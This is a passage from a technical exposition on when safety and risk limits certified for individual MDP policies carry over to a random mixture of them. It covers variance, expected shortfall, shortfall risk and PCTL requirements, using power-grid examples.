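The left side is now a weighted sum of two ordinary probabilities, so its value for the lottery is the average of its values for the components. If it is at most zero for each component, it is at most zero for the lottery, so the lottery meets the limit too. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rewriting to find the highest conditional probability that any policy can produce. The rewriting makes it possible to check a threshold in linear time when the model has no cycles.

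Although the limit carries over, the lottery's exact conditional probability is an average that weights each component's figure by its share of the alarms. Suppose one policy raises the alarm in 10% of runs and harm follows in 5% of those, while another raises it in 1% of runs and harm follows in 1% of those. Under an even draw, the alarm sounds in 5.5% of runs, and alarm and harm occur together in 0.255%. Harm therefore follows about 4.6% of alarms, rather than the plain average of 3%, because ten in eleven alarms come from the first policy. To calculate this, the certifier needs both P(H and A) and P(A) for each component, not just their ratio.

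A component that never raises the alarm adds nothing to either probability. If no component ever raises it, the conditional probability is undefined, but the rewritten inequality still holds, as 0 ≤ 0. A set of policies could therefore pass by never raising an alarm. The certifier can prevent this with a second conditional limit, such as requiring the alarm to sound in at least 95% of the runs that end in harm. That limit carries over to the lottery in the same way.

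Conditional limits on expected penalties work similarly. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, mention the expected penalty given that a system misses at least three deadlines. Limiting this to c means that the expected penalty counted only in runs with at least three missed deadlines, minus c times the probability of such a run, must be at most zero. They prove that checking whether any policy can exceed such a limit is PSPACE-complete even in models without cycles, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Once the limit is proved for each component, however, a one-line proof extends it to the lottery.

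The method fails when a requirement compares two conditional probabilities. Suppose harm must be less likely in runs that a human reviews than in runs that nobody reviews. Both policies below meet this requirement, but choosing between them at random with equal probability does not.

| Policy | Share of runs reviewed | Harm if reviewed | Harm if not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | 11% |
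| Q | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Even draw | 50% | 9.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the reviewed runs come from P, the more dangerous policy, so review now appears to make harm more likely. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A fixed limit, such as harm in at most 10% of reviewed runs, would still carry over to the lottery. The certifier has to recheck a comparison like this one for the lottery and whenever the weights change.

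### Properties that hold with probability one

A property is *almost sure* if it holds with probability exactly one. The lottery has an almost-sure property exactly when every component with positive weight has it. For a set E of trajectories with the property,

1 − P(E) = w₁·(1 − P₁(E)) + … + wₙ·(1 − Pₙ(E))

No term on the right is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when every term with a positive weight is zero.

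The theorem works in both directions, unlike the result for a limit strictly between 0 and 1. A lottery can keep the risk of a blackout below 5% even if one component's risk is 8%, because another component's lower risk can offset it. When the limit is zero, no component can be safer than required, so none can offset another's breach.

A certainty is lost even if the component that can fail has a very small positive weight. If a component with weight w > 0 fails with probability ε > 0, the lottery fails with probability at least wε, which is above zero. Suppose the component always fails and has a weight of one in a million. In a million independent runs, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The parties could accept one failure in a million runs, but that would replace a certainty with a numerical limit.

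A guarantee that holds with probability one is slightly weaker than one that holds on every trajectory. Suppose a policy keeps trying to repair a power line, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. The repair eventually succeeds with probability one, but there is a trajectory, with probability zero, on which every attempt fails. Berthon, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish four kinds of requirement along these lines. The last column follows from the averaging identity and from the fact that a lottery can produce exactly the trajectories that its components can.

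| Requirement | Meaning | Components that must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Surely | Holds on every trajectory the policy can produce | All with positive weight |
| Almost surely | Holds with probability one | All with positive weight |
| With non-zero probability | Holds with probability above zero | At least one with positive weight |
| Existentially | Holds on at least one trajectory | At least one with positive weight |

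For a requirement never to enter an unsafe state, "surely" and "almost surely" are equivalent in a finite model, because any violation happens after finitely many steps and the sequence of steps leading to it has positive probability. They can differ when the requirement is that something must eventually happen, with no deadline. An operator who needs the power back by a particular time should include that deadline in the requirement, because the repair policy above doesn't guarantee repair by any fixed time.

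*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) uses "possibly" to mean with probability above zero. An outcome is possible under a lottery if it is possible under any one component, so a lottery can make several outcomes possible that no single component makes possible together. Etessami and colleagues give an example with two places that a system might keep revisiting forever. A policy can revisit either one forever with probability one, but a deterministic policy with any chance of doing so for the second has no chance of doing so for the first. Tossing a coin to choose between two policies, one for each place, gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, a disaster that is possible under one component is possible under the lottery.

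### The worst case

The lottery's worst-case loss is the largest of its components' worst cases. Here the worst case means the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero. For any number m, the averaging identity gives

P(loss > m) = w₁·P₁(loss > m) + … + wₙ·Pₙ(loss > m)

This is zero exactly when it is zero for every component with positive weight, so m must be at least as large as the worst case of each such component.

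In the earlier grid example, policy A schedules 5 hours of cuts every month, and policy B runs a 5% risk of a 10-hour blackout. If B's weight is only 1%, the long blackout happens in 0.05% of months and the mean time without power is 4.955 hours a month, but the worst case is still 10 hours. A 10-hour limit carries over to the mixture because both policies meet it. A clinic that has six hours of battery power and needs a guarantee that no outage will last longer has to reject any lottery that includes B.

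### Checking certainties on the graph

Whether something is certain or possible in a finite model depends only on which transitions have a positive probability, not on how large those probabilities are. A verifier can therefore treat the model as a graph, with an arrow for each possible transition. If a component remembers part of its history, each point on the graph stands for a state of the world together with a state of the component's memory, and there must be finitely many of each.

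Following one component from its starting point, the verifier can check the usual requirements as follows:

- The system never enters an unsafe state if no path leads from the start to one.
- It reaches a goal with probability one if, from every point it can reach before the goal, some path still leads to the goal.
- It reaches a goal with positive probability if at least one path leads there from the start.

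The second test works because, in a finite graph, the chance of reaching the goal within some fixed number of steps is always at least some positive number, so the probability of never reaching it is zero. In the repair example, the test gives the same result whether an attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 or 1/100. The test fails if a failed attempt can destroy the line beyond repair, however unlikely that is.

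To check a requirement that the system return to some state again and again, the verifier looks for *bottom strongly connected components*, which are groups of points that the system cannot leave, with a path from each point to every other. With probability one, a run on a finite graph enters one of these groups and then visits every point in it infinitely often. The requirement is almost sure if every reachable group contains the required state, and possible if at least one does.

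Etessami and colleagues use similar methods to find out whether a suitable policy exists. For a goal that the system must reach with probability one, their algorithm removes every state from which the goal can't be reached, then every action that might lead to a removed state, and then every state with no actions left. It repeats this until nothing changes. If the starting state remains, a policy that gives every remaining action a positive probability reaches the goal with probability one. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and doesn't need linear programming. Another policy that uses only the remaining actions could still cycle forever without reaching the goal, so the verifier has to check the graph of each component policy.

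The verifier can provide an easily checked certificate with its result. For example, to show that a goal can be reached from every point, it can label each point with the number of steps on a shortest path to the goal. A checker then confirms that every point outside the goal has an arrow to a point with a smaller label. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) presents independently checkable certificates for a much wider range of requirements on infinite runs.

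The graph of a lottery has a separate copy of each component's graph and a new starting point with an arrow to each copy. Changing the weights does not change this graph unless a weight becomes zero or stops being zero. The copies must stay separate because the system follows one policy to the end. In the earlier example with controllers S and U, merging the two graphs would create a path to the unsafe state that neither graph has, and the verifier would reject a safe lottery.

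## Recompute variance and tail risk for the mixture

Some requirements limit the variance of a loss or its tail average, which is the average loss in the worst months. Both measure losses against a reference point that depends on the policy, so they are not ordinary expected values. For variance, the reference point is the policy's mean loss, and for a tail average, it is the cutoff between the policy's worst months and the rest. A lottery's reference point can differ from those of its components, so the lottery can break a limit that all of them meet. The certifier therefore has to calculate the variance or tail average of the lottery itself, which usually takes only a few numbers per component.

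### Variance

Let component *i* have mean loss μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and let μ be the lottery's mean. The expected square of the loss under component *i* is σᵢ² + μᵢ², and it averages across components like any other expected value. Subtracting μ² from that average gives the lottery's variance:

Var = Σᵢ wᵢσᵢ² + Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the average of the components' variances. The second is the variance of their means, which comes from choosing a component at random. If all the means are equal, the second sum is zero, and a variance limit that every component meets also holds for the mixture.

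In the grid example, policy A (always 5 hours of cuts) has mean 5 and variance 0, and policy B (a 5% risk of a 10-hour blackout) has mean 0.5 and variance 4.75. For an even lottery between them, the average of the variances is 2.375 and the variance of the means is 5.0625, so the total variance is about 7.44. The lottery therefore exceeds a variance limit of 5 that both policies meet.

With weight w on B, the mixture's variance is 25w − 20.25w². It exceeds B's own variance of 4.75 when w is between about 0.235 and 1, and it peaks at about 7.72 when w is about 0.62.

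If the parties have not settled the weights, the certifier can use a worst-case correction. With two components, the second sum equals w₁w₂(μ₁ − μ₂)², and w₁w₂ is at most 1/4. The lottery's variance is therefore at most the larger of the two variances plus a quarter of the squared gap between the means. For A and B this bound is 4.75 + 5.06, or about 9.81, which holds for any weights but is well above the true peak. The same correction works for more than two components if the gap is measured between the lowest and highest means.

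Another option is to replace the variance limit with a limit on the expected squared distance from a fixed number, such as 3 hours. This distance is an ordinary expected value, so the lottery meets the limit if every policy in it does. The limit also bounds the variance, because the expected squared distance from any number is at least the variance.

Variance may be the wrong quantity to limit, because it counts a month with no cuts as a deviation, just like a month with a blackout. In the even lottery, months with no cuts contribute about 48% of the variance. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes a second problem: a decision-maker who has collected unexpectedly large rewards early in a run may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance of the total small. If the concern is long outages, a limit on the expected squared excess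 over a fixed number of hours avoids both problems, and the lottery meets that limit if every policy in it does.

### When a lottery meets a variance limit that a component breaks

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that randomising can help. In their example, action a always gives a reward of zero, action b gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance must not exceed 1/2. A planner who cannot randomise has to choose a and gets nothing. Choosing b with probability p gives an expected reward of p and a variance of 2p − p², which stays within the limit for p up to about 0.29. The reward still has a variance of 1 whenever b is chosen, which is twice the limit.

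*Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which the mean cost must be at most 4 and the variance at most 2. One deterministic policy breaks the mean limit, with mean 4.5 and variance 0.25, and another breaks the variance limit, with mean 2 and variance 4. Choosing the first policy with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2 gives a mean of 4 and a variance of 2, so the mixture meets both limits exactly. Of that variance, 0.2 comes from the first policy, 0.8 from the second and 1 from the gap between their means.

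This cannot happen if every component breaks the variance limit, because the lottery's variance is never below the average of theirs.

Finding such a lottery is much harder than checking one. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether any policy meets given limits on mean and variance is NP-hard, even when the variance limit is zero. In their proof, half the runs end immediately with a total of zero, while the rest pass through a series of states in which the policy adds or subtracts a given whole number. The variance is zero only if the additions and subtractions cancel out, so finding the policy means dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, a well-known hard problem. To check a particular lottery, the certifier needs only each component's mean and variance and the formula above.

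Some kinds of variance behave differently. Brázdil and colleagues distinguish *global variance*, which measures how much the average reward varies between runs, from *local variance*, which measures how much the rewards within a run differ from that run's average. In their example, a video stream delivers 6 megabits every third second and nothing in between. Every run averages 2 megabits a second, so the global variance is zero, but the local variance is 8 and the viewer sees constant stuttering.

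Local variance is computed within each trajectory, so its expected value under the mixture is the weighted average of the components' expected values, and a limit that every component meets also holds for the mixture. Global variance has an extra term, the variance between the components' means. Suppose one policy delivers a steady 1 megabit a second and the other a steady 3. Each has zero local and global variance, but an even lottery between them has local variance 0 and global variance 1.

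Local variance does depend on drawing the policy only once. In another example from Brázdil and colleagues, one policy produces costs that alternate between 0 and 2, while the other always produces 2. An even lottery between them has an expected local variance of 0.5. A memoryless policy that, on average, takes each action equally often switches between the two patterns during the run, which raises the figure to 0.75.

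### One draw for a thousand grids, or a thousand draws

Suppose 1,000 grids use the even lottery between A and B. The operators can make one draw for the whole fleet or a separate draw for each grid. Either way, each grid has a mean of 2.75 hours without power and a variance of 7.44, but the distribution of the fleet's average is very different in the two cases.

Assume that once the policies are fixed, blackouts on different grids are independent. For a fleet of n grids, the variance of the fleet's average is

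- with one shared draw, Σᵢ wᵢσᵢ² / n + Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²
- with separate draws, (Σᵢ wᵢσᵢ² + Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²) / n

For 1,000 grids, the variance of the fleet's average monthly hours without power is about 5.06 with a shared draw and about 0.007 with separate draws. With a shared draw, the fleet averages 5 hours in half of all months and close to 0.5 in the other half, and adding grids does not reduce this swing. With separate draws, the average stays close to 2.75 hours, and in the worst tenth of months it is only about 2.9, compared with 5 for a shared draw. Dividing the fleet into ten regions with one draw each gives a variance of about 0.51.

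The same calculation applies to one grid over time. If the operator draws once a year, the twelve-month average has a variance of about 5.26. With a new draw every month, the variance is about 0.62, provided each month starts afresh.

Separate draws can be less safe than a shared draw. With a shared draw, the whole fleet runs A or the whole fleet runs B, so any fleet requirement that fits the averaging identity holds for the mixture if it holds for both fleet-wide policies. With separate draws, as with a fresh draw at every step, most of the possible combinations have no certificate. For example, a fleet of cars is safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but if each car tosses its own coin, some can meet head-on. Separate draws are suitable when the systems do not affect one another, or when a verifier has also checked the mixed combinations.

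### The worst tenth of months

The *expected shortfall* at 10%, also known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. If cases tie at the cutoff, the average includes only enough of them to make up the 10%.

For policy A, every month has 5 hours of cuts, so the expected shortfall is 5. For policy B, the worst tenth consists of the 5% of months with a 10-hour blackout and another 5% with no cuts, so the average is also 5. In the even lottery, 2.5% of months have the blackout and half have 5 hours of cuts. The worst tenth contains all of the blackout months and 7.5% of months with 5 hours of cuts, and its average is

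(0.025 × 10 + 0.075 × 5) / 0.1 = 6.25 hours

Both policies meet a limit of 5 hours exactly, and the lottery exceeds it by a quarter.

This happens because half of B's own worst tenth consists of months when nothing went wrong, and in the lottery, months under A take their place. With weight w on B, the expected shortfall is 5 + 2.5w up to w of about 0.947, the point at which there are just enough A months to fill the rest of the worst tenth. It peaks there near 7.4 hours, then falls as 50 − 45w, returning to 5 when B always runs. So if an operator who always uses B switches to A for about one month in twenty, the expected shortfall rises by almost half, even though long blackouts become slightly rarer.

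This is an instance of a general theorem. *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (Tselishchev, 2019) proves that a mixture's expected shortfall is never below the weighted average of its components' expected shortfalls. The paper works with profits, but the same argument applies to losses.

The first step is to find the share αᵢ of each component's runs that falls in the worst tenth of the lottery's runs. If runs tie at the cutoff, the same fraction of the tied runs counts for every component. In the even lottery, the worst tenth contains 15% of A's months and 5% of B's, which average to 10% when weighted by the draw probabilities. The lottery's total loss in its worst tenth is then the total loss over the worst 15% of A's months and the worst 5% of B's, weighted by the same probabilities.

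The next step is to adjust each share to exactly 10%. This removes 5% of A's months, each with a loss of at least 5 hours, the threshold for the lottery's worst tenth. It adds 5% of B's months, each with a loss of at most 5 hours. The weighted amounts added and removed are equal, so the total loss cannot rise. The weighted average of the components' own expected shortfalls is therefore no higher than the lottery's expected shortfall. Here that average is 5 hours, compared with 6.25 for the lottery.

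The two are equal if the same loss marks the edge of the worst tenth in every component, because then no adjustment is needed. Tselishchev extends the theorem to *spectral risk measures*, which are weighted averages of expected shortfalls at different percentages. Except in special cases such as the mean, a certifier cannot assume that a limit on one of these measures holds for the mixture because it holds for every component, either.

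The theorem concerns lotteries, whereas the familiar result that diversification reduces expected shortfall concerns pooled losses. A utility pools losses when it uses A in one district and B in another of equal size. The average across the two districts is then 7.5 hours in 5% of months and 2.5 hours otherwise, so the worst tenth of months averages 5 hours. For any set of losses, pooling gives an expected shortfall at or below the weighted average of the individual expected shortfalls, while a lottery gives one at or above it. In finance, "convex risk measure" refers to pooling, so the term does not imply that limits carry over to lotteries.

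The theorem also implies that if every component breaks a limit on expected shortfall, the lottery breaks it too. The same effect can help someone who wants a large tail average. Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023), in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, study a planner who maximises the average of the best rewards rather than limiting the worst losses. They find that in some problems no deterministic policy based only on the current state is optimal. They also prove that there is always an optimal policy that randomises over at most two actions.

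### Evaluate every component at one shared threshold

A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Xia and colleagues use, offers a repair. For a loss X and a worst share α, it defines expected shortfall as the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + E[(X − t)⁺] / α

where (X − t)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. Raising t by one hour adds one hour to the first term and reduces the second by about P(X > t) / α. The two balance when the loss exceeds t in a share α of cases, so the best threshold is the edge of the worst share.

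For a fixed threshold t, the formula contains only an expected value, so its value for the lottery is the average of its values for the components. Any threshold gives an upper bound on the expected shortfall, because the expected shortfall is the formula's minimum over t. The certifier can therefore evaluate every component at the same threshold and average the results to get an upper bound on the lottery's expected shortfall.

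With a threshold of 5 hours and α = 0.1, the grid policies give:

| Policy | Expected hours above 5 | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Even lottery | 0.125 | 6.25 |

The figure for the lottery is exact because its worst tenth starts at 5 hours. Both policies also meet the requirement "at most 0.25 expected hours above the fifth each month". The lottery therefore meets it too for any weights, so its expected shortfall never exceeds 7.5 hours, close to the actual maximum of 7.4.

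The threshold has to be the same for every component. At a threshold of zero, B's value is 5, which proves that B alone meets a limit of 5. A needs a threshold of 5 for the same result. Averaging these two figures would give 5 for the lottery, which is false. (Barrier functions likewise have to be shared if the operator redraws during a run.)

Any threshold gives a valid bound, but a poor choice makes it loose. If B's weight is 0.99, a threshold of 5 gives a bound of about 7.48, while a threshold of zero gives the exact figure of 5.45. The lottery's bound is a convex function of t, so the certifier can find the best threshold with a simple search. When the weights change, the old threshold still gives a valid bound if the certifier averages the components' values with the new weights, though it may no longer be the best threshold.

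To calculate the expected excess, the verifier may need to add the running total of losses to the state, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis do for variance. If each step's loss is a whole number between −K and K, a run of T steps has at most 2KT + 1 possible totals, so the enlarged model stays manageable when K and T are moderate.

If the existing certificates state only that each component's expected shortfall is at most c, and losses are never negative, then any lottery over those components has an expected shortfall of at most 2c. The proof uses c as the shared threshold. Under each component, the loss exceeds c in at most a share α of runs, and those runs contribute at most αc to the expected loss. The expected excess over c is therefore at most αc, and the formula gives at most c + c.

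For A and B, this bound is 10 hours. If B's blackouts were much longer and rarer, with the same expected shortfall at 10%, a lottery's expected shortfall could approach 1.9 times the original limit, so the factor of two can't be reduced much in general. Parties who need a lottery to stay below 10 hours for any weights can certify each component at 5 hours.

### Risk measures that carry over

Several other risk measures account for large losses but still carry over to the lottery. For each one marked "yes" below, the lottery's value lies between the components' values.

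| Measure of hours without power | A | B | Even lottery | Limit carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Variance | 0 | 4.75 | 7.44 | No |
| Expected shortfall at 10% | 5 | 5 | 6.25 | No |
| 90% quantile | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.5 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.66 | Yes |
| Expectile, excesses counted nine times as much | 5 | 3.21 | 4.76 | Yes |

The *90% quantile*, also known as value-at-risk, is the smallest number of hours that at least 90% of months stay within. Limiting it to 5 hours means that the loss exceeds 5 hours with probability at most 10%. This is an ordinary limit on a probability, so it carries over to the mixture. But the quantile does not depend on how bad the remaining months are, so B's is zero whether its blackouts last ten hours or ten days.

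Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, recommend *median shortfall* for setting banks' capital requirements. Median shortfall is the median loss in a chosen worst share of cases, whereas expected shortfall is the mean. The median loss in the worst tenth of months is the 95% quantile, so a limit on it also carries over to the mixture. However, it ignores the size of losses in the worst 5% of months. Kou and Peng reply that expected shortfall can also fail to reflect a huge loss. They construct a series of distributions in which the largest loss grows without limit while its probability shrinks just enough to keep expected shortfall the same. This supports including a separate limit on the worst case in a safety requirement, whichever tail measure the parties choose.

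*Entropic risk* gives more weight to larger losses by using an exponential function. For a number θ above zero, it equals

(1/θ) · log E[exp(θX)]

A limit of c on this measure is equivalent to a limit of exp(θc) on the expected value of exp(θX), so it carries over to the lottery. A larger θ puts more weight on the worst outcomes. The table shows that the lottery's figure can be slightly above the average of its components' figures, which is 4.62 here. The limit still carries over, because this only requires that the lottery's figure never exceed the largest of its components' figures.

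Means and entropic risk are both examples of *shortfall risk*, which is different from expected shortfall despite the name. Its definition uses a penalty function ℓ that never decreases as the loss grows. Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, define the risk as the smallest number m for which

E[ℓ(X − m)] ≤ 0

The risk is the smallest amount m that the operator would have to subtract from every loss to make the expected penalty at most zero. If the risk is at most c under every component, subtracting any amount above c makes the expected penalty at most zero under every component, and therefore under the lottery. The lottery's risk is then also at most c. This works because all components share the same reference point, the limit c.

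An *expectile* is the shortfall risk for a penalty with two slopes, one for losses above m and a smaller one for losses below it. In the table, each hour above m counts nine times as much as an hour below. B's expectile is 3.21 hours, because nine times the expected excess above that level, 9 × 0.05 × 6.79, equals the expected amount below it, 0.95 × 3.21. If both sides count equally, the expectile is the mean. Unlike a quantile, an expectile rises when the blackouts get longer.

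### Convex level sets

To find out whether another risk measure carries over, a certifier can start by checking mixtures of two distributions that have the same risk. If such mixtures always have that risk too, the measure has what Delbaen and colleagues call *convex level sets*. Expected shortfall does not have this property, since A and B each have an expected shortfall of 5 but their 50/50 mixture has 6.25. Stefan Weber published an example of this failure in 2006.

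Convex level sets are enough for inheritance if the risk measure meets two further conditions. The risk must never fall when losses rise, and adding a fixed loss to every run must raise the risk by exactly that amount. Suppose policy F has a risk of 3 hours and policy G has a risk of 5. Adding two hours to every loss under F raises its risk to 5, so convex level sets imply that a lottery between the changed F and G also has risk 5. Removing the extra two hours lowers some losses and raises none, so the lottery between the original F and G has risk at most 5. A similar argument shows that its risk is at least 3. This lower bound means that two rejected policies cannot form an accepted lottery.

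A risk limit can carry over to a mixture even if the risk measure lacks convex level sets. For example, suppose a policy's risk is the larger of its mean and its 90% quantile. A limit on this risk limits both quantities, so it carries over. But if the mean is larger for one policy and the quantile is larger for the other, a random mixture of the two can have a lower risk than either. A certifier who finds that a measure lacks convex level sets should check whether mixing raises the risk or lowers it.

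Four results show which measures have the property, under different conditions. All four are limited to measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) contains the third.

| Result | Measures considered | Those with convex level sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weber (2006) | Monetary measures, under regularity conditions | Shortfall risks |
| Delbaen and colleagues | Convex monetary measures of bounded losses | Shortfall risks, including ones with infinite penalties |
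| Ziegel | Coherent measures | Expectiles (including the mean) and the worst case |
| Kou and Peng | Distortion measures | The mean, quantiles, and weighted averages of the best and worst cases |

A *monetary* measure satisfies the two conditions above and assigns zero risk to zero loss. It is *convex* if the risk of a weighted average of losses is never more than the same weighted average of their risks, and *coherent* if, in addition, doubling every loss doubles the risk. A *distortion* measure averages the losses after changing their probabilities with a fixed function, which can give the largest losses extra weight. In the last row, "quantiles" includes averages of the two possible values when a quantile is not unique.

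One of Weber's regularity conditions requires that some fixed gain can compensate for a loss of any size if the loss is rare enough. This excludes the worst case as a measure of risk, because it counts a catastrophe fully however unlikely the catastrophe is. Delbaen and colleagues drop the condition and allow infinite penalties. Their theorem then covers combinations such as "at most 5 hours on average and never more than 12". The penalty is the total minus 5 hours for totals up to 12 hours, and infinite beyond that.

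The results also affect how an operator can check risk forecasts once a lottery is running. A risk measure is *elicitable* if there is a score that compares a forecast with the actual loss and has its lowest expected value when the forecast is correct. Squared error is such a score for the mean. Ziegel gives a short proof, credited to Kent Osband, that an elicitable measure must have convex level sets. If the same forecast minimises the expected score under two distributions, it also minimises the expected score under their mixture, which is a weighted average of the two expected scores.

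Expected shortfall is therefore not elicitable, so no score can reliably rank two forecasts of it. (The converse of Osband's theorem is false. The worst case has convex level sets, but Ziegel proves that it is not elicitable.)

Kou and Peng describe later work that found ways to score forecasts of expected shortfall and its quantile together, under some conditions on the distributions. This fits Tselishchev's result that a lottery's expected shortfall is the plain average of its components' expected shortfalls when the components share a threshold. But Kou and Peng warn that the forecast with the better joint score may still give the worse estimate of expected shortfall. An operator who fixes the threshold in advance can avoid this difficulty by monitoring the average excess over it, which is an ordinary mean.

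## Sort temporal-logic requirements into those that carry over and those that do not

Many safety requirements concern the order and timing of events rather than a total such as hours without power. Verification researchers write them in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. Whether such a requirement carries over to a lottery depends mainly on where the probabilities appear in the formula.

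### LTL and PCTL

A formula of *linear temporal logic* (LTL) is true or false of a single run. Kalagarla and colleagues build such formulas from facts about the current state, using "not", "and", "next" and "until". The other operators are defined from these. For example, "eventually safe" is short for "true until safe", and "always safe" means "not eventually unsafe". Etessami and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a server eventually respond to every client request.

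An LTL formula contains no probabilities, so the certifier adds one outside it, as in "with probability at least 0.99, every request eventually gets a response". The runs that satisfy the formula are a set of trajectories, so the averaging identity applies, and the lottery meets the limit if every policy in it does. Requirements of this form therefore survive mixing, however long the formula is and however often it uses "or" or "until", because the formula only determines which runs belong to the set.

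*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) puts probabilities inside the formula. Its main operator, P≥q(φ), is true at a point in a run if, from there on, φ comes true with probability at least q. Since φ can contain the same operator, one probability can appear inside another. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that must have, at every point of every possible run, a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching a good state within 5 steps.

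To evaluate a PCTL formula, a verifier applies the policy to the MDP. The result is a *Markov chain*, a random process with no choices left to make. If the policy has memory, each state of this chain is the whole history of the run so far (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025, *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*).

A PCTL formula whose only probability operator is at the front is an ordinary limit on a probability, so it carries over. Several such limits joined by "and" also carry over. Limits joined by "or" might not, and nor might formulas with one probability operator inside another.

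### Limits joined by "or"

In the earlier example from Etessami and colleagues, action 1 reaches goals 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.6 and 0, and action 2 reaches them with probabilities 0 and 0.8. Suppose the requirement is "goal 1 with probability at least 0.6, or goal 2 with probability at least 0.8". Each action meets it, but choosing between them with equal probability reaches the goals with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, which meets neither limit. With weight w on action 1, the probabilities are 0.6w and 0.8(1 − w), so any mixture that gives both actions positive weight fails.

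A slightly different requirement, "with probability at least 0.6, the run reaches goal 1 or goal 2", does carry over. Action 1 reaches at least one of the goals with probability 0.6, action 2 with probability 0.8, and an even random choice between them with probability 0.7. Here the "or" is part of the LTL formula and describes what may happen in a run, whereas in the requirement that fails it joins two limits on probabilities. Requirements written in everyday English often don't make clear which is meant, so the certifier should ask for the formula.

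A requirement that one limit must hold if another does is equivalent to an "or", and a random mixture can violate it even when every policy in the mixture complies. Suppose an operator who imports power in at least 90% of months must warn the neighbouring grid in at least 90% of months. The operator must then either import in fewer than 90% of months or warn in at least 90%. One policy imports in 85% of months and never warns, and another always imports and always warns, so both comply. An equal random mix of the two imports in 92.5% of months but warns in only 50%, so it does not comply.

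Etessami and colleagues use "if" statements of this kind to verify a large system one part at a time. They prove that if a part's controller meets one limit, the part's output meets another. The proof covers every possible controller, including any lottery. Checking the statement separately for each policy in a lottery would not be enough, because the lottery could still violate it.

A required minimum gap between two probabilities does not carry over, because it also contains an implicit "or", since either probability may be the larger. If one policy reaches two goals with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and another with 0.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.2 for each policy but zero for a 50/50 random choice between them. A maximum gap carries over because it is two limits joined by "and". Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, find that minimum gaps also make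 the search for a policy harder. With a fixed number of target sets, the search takes polynomial time for lists of ordinary comparisons but is NP-complete if the lists can include minimum gaps.

The certifier can test a requirement that contains "or" by rewriting it as a list of alternatives, each made up of limits joined by "and". If every component meets the same alternative, the lottery does too. If the components rely on different alternatives, the certifier has to average the components' probabilities, check the result against the requirement, and repeat this whenever the weights change. Etessami and colleagues use the same rewriting to search for policies, and warn that the number of alternatives can grow exponentially with the length of the requirement.

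### A probability inside another probability

Consider the requirement "with probability at least 0.9, the next state is one from which the system recovers with probability at least 0.8". In PCTL this is

P≥0.9( next P≥0.8( eventually recovered ) )

Policy 1 always goes to a damaged state s and recovers from it with probability 0.8. Policy 2 goes to s with probability 0.1 and never recovers from it, but otherwise goes straight to safety, which counts as recovered. Both policies pass, because every run under policy 1 and exactly 90% of runs under policy 2 reach a state from which recovery is likely enough. If each policy is chosen with probability 0.5, whether the mixture passes depends on whether the state records which policy was chosen.

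| Policy | Runs that go to s | Probability of recovery from s | Runs that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100% | 0.8 | 100% |
| Policy 2 | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| Even draw, hidden | 55% | 0.727 | 45% |
| Even draw, recorded | 55% | 0.8 or 0, depending on the draw | 95% |

An observer who cannot see the draw knows only that the system is in s. The system reaches s in 55% of runs and recovers from it in 40% of all runs, so the probability of recovery from s is 0.40/0.55, or 0.727. That is below 0.8, so s no longer qualifies, even for runs under policy 1. Only the 45% of runs that go straight to safety still count. With weight w on policy 1, that share is 0.9(1 − w), so no lottery between the two policies passes.

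If the state records which policy was drawn, s becomes two states: "s under policy 1", which qualifies, and "s under policy 2", which doesn't. Half of all runs follow policy 1, and all of them qualify. 90% of the other half also qualify, so 95% of all runs do.

More generally, if the draw is recorded, any requirement with a single probability limit at the front carries over, whatever the formula inside it. Each component's runs then satisfy or break the inner formula as they would without the draw, so the draw affects only the outermost probability, which is an average of the components' probabilities. The requirement carries over even if the inner formula joins probability limits with "or".

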